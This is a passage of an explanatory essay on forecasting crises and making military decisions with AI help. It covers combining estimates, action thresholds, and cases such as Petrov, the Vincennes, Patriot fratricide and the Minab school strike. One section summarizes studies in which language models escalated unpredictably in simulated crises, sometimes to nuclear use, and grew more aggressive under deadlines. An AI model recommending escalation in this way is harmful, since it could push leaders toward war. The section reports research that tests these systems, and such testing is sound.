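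Neither remedy transfers easily to forecasts about AI. Forecasters in recent years have tended to expect progress too late, so a government that stretched every AI timeline by half, as it might for a missile, would have made its forecasts worse. There is also no set of finished projects to compare with a machine that can do all human work, and people don't agree on what would count as one. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

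Extending a measured trend avoids some of this vagueness, but a small difference in the trend can change the predicted date a lot. METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose a rival's system now handles tasks that take a person eight hours, and the minister wants to know when it will handle a month's work (about 160 hours). That requires 4.3 doublings, which would take 30 months at the old pace but 17 if each doubling takes four months. The system would still fail about half of these longer tasks, so it may be useless for work that has to be right.

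With this much uncertainty, planning for several dates is better than arguing over one. The minister's staff could describe an early, a middle and a late arrival, give each a rough probability, and name a test result that would make each more likely. They could then look for measures that help in all three cases, such as better security for the country's own AI models, and list separately those that make sense only if the early date is right.

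An AI system can help with these estimates by comparing a plan with hundreds of past projects in an afternoon. But its training data may include the outcomes of famous projects, so a fair test would have it forecast the next milestone, rather than the final date, of projects that are still under way. Staff should also ask the system which past projects it used and rerun the estimate with a different set. If the date moves by two years, the estimate depends heavily on which projects were used, and the minister should see both dates.

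## Turning the forecast into a decision, with weeks or with minutes

A minister who has questioned an estimate and sought a second opinion still has to decide whether to act. Suppose the ministry's staff estimate a 20% chance that the neighboring country attacks by June, and the machine's estimate is 60%. The minister could reinforce the border and move people out of the nearest towns. An attack on an unprepared border would cause a loss of 100 units. These measures would cost 40 units whether or not an attack comes, and would prevent the whole loss if one does.

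### Combining 20% and 60%

The staff should first find out why the figures are so far apart. They may know of a private assurance from the neighbor's president, or the machine may have used a budget decree that nobody at the ministry has read. Exchanging such facts can narrow the gap, and the staff then need a formula only for the difference that remains.

A common way to combine estimates is to average their log-odds. The office converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithms, averages them and converts the result back. A chance of 20% means odds of 0.25 to 1, and 60% means 1.5 to 1. If *w* is the weight on the machine, the combined odds are

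0.25^(1 − *w*) × 1.5^*w*.

Equal weights give odds of 0.61, or a probability of 38%. A weight of 0.7 on the machine gives odds of 0.88, or 47%.

A plain average of the two probabilities would be 40%, but averaging log-odds handles new evidence more consistently. If a report arrives that doubles the odds of an attack, the office gets 55% whether it updates the combined figure or updates both estimates and then combines them. With plain averages, it gets 57% the first way and 54% the second. But one extreme forecast can dominate a log-odds average. If the staff had said 0.1%, the log-odds average with equal weights would be about 4%, compared with 30% for the plain average. An office can limit this effect by treating any forecast below 2% as 2%.

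Both kinds of average suit estimators that used much the same evidence. If the staff and the machine used entirely separate evidence, the office should instead multiply the starting odds by the effect of each. Suppose one border crisis in four ends in an attack, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. The staff's evidence lowered those odds by a quarter, and the machine's multiplied them by 4.5. Together they give odds of 1.125 to 1, or a 53% chance of an attack. Most real cases fall between these two, as when both estimators used the news but only the staff had the embassy's cables.

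The forecast log is the best guide to the weight. Staff can try weights from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on the resolved questions that both estimators answered, and keep the weight with the lowest Brier score. They should do this before a crisis. Otherwise a political dispute will look technical, because an official who wants to reinforce the border will argue for 0.7 and a colleague who doesn't will argue for 0.5.

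### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than waiting. If the chance of an attack is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × 100, and protection costs 40. Protection is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 40%. In general, the minister should protect when

*p* > *C*/*L*,

where *C* is the cost of protection and *L* is the loss it prevents.

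The minister would leave the border as it is at 38% and reinforce it at 47%. The decision switches to reinforcing when the weight on the machine's estimate passes 0.55. The average loss from a mistake this close to the threshold is small. Reinforcing loses 2 units if the true chance is 38%, and holding back loses 7 if it is 47%. Trusting the wrong estimator completely loses much more, 20 units on average, either by reinforcing when the staff are right or by holding back when the machine is right.

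The costs deserve as much scrutiny as the forecast. If protection prevented only 80 of the 100 units, the threshold would rise to 50%, and neither combined estimate would reach it. Reinforcing the border may also deter or provoke the neighbor, so the minister needs separate forecasts for acting and for not acting. The machine can help estimate these costs, but weighing a closed airport against a lost town is a political judgment.

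### If "60%" means 45%

If the log shows that events this machine forecasts at 60% happen 45% of the time, the office should replace 60% with 45% before combining forecasts.

| Weight on the machine | Combined estimate using 60% | Combined estimate using 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 42% |
| Weight needed to reach 40% | 0.55 | 0.83 |

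After the correction, the quarrel between 0.5 and 0.7 no longer matters, because both weights leave the estimate below the threshold.

If the 45% comes from 27 attacks or call-ups in 60 forecasts, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 33% to 58%. The staff should also correct the old forecasts before using them to choose the weight. A weight chosen by testing uncorrected forecasts already includes a penalty for the machine's exaggeration, so applying it to corrected forecasts would penalize the exaggeration twice.

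### What another week is worth

The minister can also wait a week for better information. Suppose an agent in the neighbor's transport ministry will report whether the army has reserved the railways. The agent will report a reservation 80% of the time if an attack is coming and 20% of the time if not.

A report of a reservation raises the chance of an attack from 38% to 71%, and a report of no reservation lowers it to 13%. The minister would protect only if a reservation is reported. The danger is that the attack comes during the week, before any protection is in place. The table lists a 5% chance of this and also shows a weaker source, which is right 60% of the time.

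| Choice | Expected cost if the chance is 38% | Expected cost if the chance is 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision today | 38.0 (no protection) | 40.0 (protection) |
| Wait for the strong source | 27.1 | 31.1 |
| Wait for the weak source | 36.0 | 40.4 |

With the strong source, waiting is worth about 11 units in one case and 9 in the other, so the minister should be willing to accept a loss of up to that much for the week of collection. With the weak source, waiting is worth 2 units at 38% and has a negative value at 47%.

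Information is valuable here only because it can change the decision. A source whose most reassuring report would still leave the chance at 42% is useless to a minister with a threshold of 40%. Before asking for more collection, the minister should ask which result would lead to a different order. Waiting also does more harm if reinforcements need ten days to arrive, because the delay uses up time that the troops need.

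### When to prefer reversible steps

A partial measure may be better than either waiting or full protection. Suppose the army can cancel leave and move fuel forward at a cost of 8 units, which would reduce the loss from an attack from 100 units to 70. This is better than doing nothing when the chance of an attack is above about 27% (8/30). Full protection becomes the best option only above about 46%. At 38%, the partial measure has the lowest expected cost, 34.6 units.

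Partial steps are most attractive when the estimate is near a threshold, decisive news is expected soon, and the army can easily reverse the step. They are a poor choice if they use up the trucks that full protection would need. Repeating them can also wear out the army, for example if an office cancels leave after every alarm.

A step is reversible only if someone can stop it in time. In 1914, Germany's mobilization plan led directly to an invasion of its neighbors, which left almost no time to call it off. The US operation against a Chinese ship in spring 2026 could still be called off when officials discovered the chatbot's error, because nobody had yet boarded the ship.

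### Why a preemptive strike needs a different rule

It would be a serious mistake for a minister to use the same 40% to decide whether to strike first. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary attack and start the war that the minister feared, rather than waste 40 units on unnecessary reinforcements.

In general, acting beats doing nothing when *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *B* is the benefit of acting on a true one. For protection, *H* is 40 and *B* is 60, which gives 40% again. If striking first would cut the loss from a real attack from 100 to 70, and a strike made in error would start a war with a loss of 100, then *B* is 30, *H* is 100, and the threshold is 100/130, or 77%. If striking first reduced the loss by only 10, the threshold would be 91%.

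Even 77% is too generous to a strike, since the minister could choose protection instead of doing nothing. In this example, a strike leads to a loss of at least 70 units and protection to a loss of 40, so protection is better at every probability, including 100%. A strike could look better if protection worked badly, but the minister would need evidence about the defenses to show that.

A track record can't support such high thresholds either. An office would need about 350 resolved forecasts of 91% to confirm, to within three points, that such events happen 91% of the time, and no office has watched 350 suspected surprise attacks. The law is also a barrier to striking first, because the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and governments dispute how imminent an attack must be before they may use force. A known threshold for striking first is also dangerous,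 because it gives the neighbor a reason to strike before the minister's forecast reaches the threshold.

### Four cases with minutes to decide

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust such a new system. Ground radar could check the warning only some minutes later, because it could not detect missiles below the horizon, and it showed none. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

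Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, but the evidence was more reassuring than that. Suppose the system gives one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack that year is 1%. About 99% of alarms will then be false, even if the system catches every attack. Suppose also that nearly all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, while only one real attack in twenty would begin with that few. The chance that this alarm was real then falls to about 1 in 2,000. Petrov's report was one step in a longer chain, so nobody can say that a different report would have led to war.

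The second case involved the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The captain shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

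The crew seem to have misread the system rather than considered its answer and rejected it, though people often cite the incident as a case of humans overruling a machine. They were under great stress, because intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before. The display gave altitude as a number, so an officer had to compare readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Reading the altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart, would have exposed the error. A second opinion also existed from the captain of a nearby US frigate, who had judged that the aircraft was no threat.

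The opposite error occurred in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its crews could stop an automatic launch, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to confirm the target before the system fired, and did so.

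In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed both people and machines. The Army preferred the automatic mode for its speed, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to trust it. A track from another radar, or a call to a headquarters with a fuller picture of the airspace, could have shown that the "missile" was an aircraft. The British inquiry found that the battery that hit the Tornado lacked communications equipment that would have helped, and that its crew had about a minute to decide.

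The Navy taught its crews to rely on their own judgment, while the Army taught its crews to rely on the system, although the two systems could do much the same things. Both services killed people they did not mean to kill. A crew needs more than a general attitude of trust or distrust to judge whether a particular track is wrong.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

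The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, so the officials' images may have been older than reported, or the officials may have missed signs of the school in them.

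The listing went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the recommended targets for the first day included the school. Staff used to need hours to prepare such a list, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.

People disagree about how much AI was to blame. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on Maven too much and, for reasons nobody has explained, expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

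A UN fact-finding mission emphasized different points in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found US forces acted recklessly and relied on unverified intelligence that a senior commander was present. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school was the intended point of impact, and that the White House and State Department rejected the report.

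The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it has not published them. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) described a nearly finished report that senior officials meant to withhold until after the elections. The report was still unreleased on November 26, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

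The evidence so far suggests that the false label predated the AI system's involvement. The system quickly placed the mislabeled entry at the top of a list, and some staff took the lack of warnings about the data as reassurance. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors.

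Several checks were possible. A recent satellite image would have shown a school, and a search of the second intelligence system would have found the analyst's note. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed such targets in recent years. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by about 90%, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed this site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions another, optional vetting step but says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

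Petrov and the crews in the other cases had only minutes because missiles or aircraft seemed to be approaching. The building in Minab was stationary. The hurry came from a plan to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so the planners could have allowed more time for this one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Maven organizes information about targets, but a leader might also ask a language model what to do next. Two 2024 studies tested how models, now several generations old, behave in fictional crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was among the most violent. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional clash between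 the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and they reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

A 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others in the same scenarios. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action when advising the United States and Britain than when advising Russia and China.

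In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat escalation under time pressure as a risk for military use, and want the Pentagon to test its systems in hurried and escalation-prone settings.

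These results are weaker evidence about advice to real leaders than the 95% figure suggests. Payne's models played characters in a story and chose from a ladder of actions that included nuclear use. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended. No human teams played the same games, so the study can't show that people would have done better. Advising a worried minister is also a different role from playing to win.

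Two findings still matter for advice. If models disagree about identical scenarios, a government's choice of supplier may influence whether it is advised to wait or to strike. And if a deadline alone makes a model more aggressive, its advice may be least reliable when leaders have the least time to question it. An office can check for the deadline effect as it would for sycophancy, by running the same crisis scenario many times with and without the line "You must answer within ten minutes" and counting how often the system recommends force.

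A simpler precaution is to ask the model only for the probability of an attack and its likely consequences, and to apply a threshold that people have already set. The model's bias toward escalation could still distort the probability. People can detect that distortion from the log, but they have no comparable way to score a recommendation to go to war.

### Does AI take time away or give it back?

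Critics argued in 2026 that the scenarios generative AI can produce for nuclear planners make crises less stable in three ways. Planners who read many vivid simulations of nuclear war may come to see an unlikely path as normal. A model may also turn an ambiguous move, such as the dispersal of submarines, into a confident story about hostile intent. And if each side prepares for what its own simulations show, the other side will see those preparations and respond.

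Optimists reply that AI can detect preparations earlier and filter out false alarms, which would give leaders more time. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler add that a machine's lack of emotion may help a leader see a crisis as the opponent does and find opportunities for restraint. In a 2024 Taiwan crisis exercise hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, participants took longer to decide because they examined the reasons for the AI's recommendations.

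Neither side has much evidence from real nuclear crises. Critics rely on psychology and fictional scenarios, while optimists rely on what the technology could do if planners used it well. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on how people use the time AI saves. Suppose leaders have 25 minutes from the first warning, and AI cuts the work of comparing sensors from ten minutes to two. They gain eight minutes to call the adversary or wait for radar, unless someone makes the deadline eight minutes earlier.

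The war in Iran is a discouraging precedent because Maven saved hours of staff work, and commanders used the faster process to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the command had reportedly run short of targets, but the war continued.

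### Checks to prepare in advance

Leaders who have only minutes to decide can use only the checks that already exist. The first is a list of agreed thresholds, on which the more dangerous actions require more than meeting a numerical threshold. The list below uses the figures from the border example and invented rules for everything else.

| Action | Who may order it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel leave and move fuel | Army chief | Combined forecast above 27% |
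| Reinforce the border | Minister | Combined forecast above 46%, with the machine's figure corrected from the log |
| Fire at an approaching aircraft | Ship or battery commander | Two readings agree on its height and course, and a second unit confirms them if it can be reached |
| Strike a fixed site | Named commander | A satellite image less than 30 days old, and a search of every intelligence system |
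| Attack another country first | Cabinet | No forecast is sufficient on its own |

The list should also state what happens when a condition can't be met, such as whether the battery commander fires or holds if no second unit answers. The people writing the list should settle this before anyone is on watch. The answer may reasonably differ between a ship at sea, where one missile could kill the crew, and a battery guarding an empty depot.

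A second type of sensor can catch errors that the first can't. If satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in 100, independently, both will do so on only one day in 10,000. But requiring both to confirm an attack means missing more real ones. If each detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%, which nearly doubles the misses. Requiring two sensors is therefore sensible before a counterattack but too strict for sending crews to their posts.

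Each sensor's readings also have to reach the decision-maker separately. On November 9, 1979, screens at the US air defense command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computers. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. A system that merges all its sources into one picture can hide such a disagreement. According to Ynetnews, the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo drew on both open sources and classified intercepts, but its user received only a single answer, which was wrong.

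A named person should have the power to stop the action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that one individual be accountable for each engagement in which AI has generated the target or recommended lethal force. Being accountable for a strike afterward is different from having the authority to stop it, and an office needs to assign both. Stopping a strike should be easier than ordering one, and the person who stops it should not need to prove that the machine is wrong.

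That person also needs time. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 167 hours. Finishing in one day would take about seven reviewers working around the clock, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The one specialist left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could have reviewed 48 targets in a shift, so planning for 1,000 targets with one reviewer is in effect a decision not to review most of them.

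The last preparation is to rehearse with a system that is sometimes wrong. Crews learn to confirm whatever the system shows if it is right in every drill, as the Patriot crews did, and to ignore it if it is always wrong. In an exercise with 20 incidents, the system might be right in 12, report an attack that isn't happening in four, and miss a real one in four. The crew shouldn't know which are which. Instructors can then count the false alarms the crew accepted, the correct warnings it rejected, and the attacks it missed because the system gave no warning. They should run the exercise on separate computers, so that nobody outside the room mistakes it for an attack.
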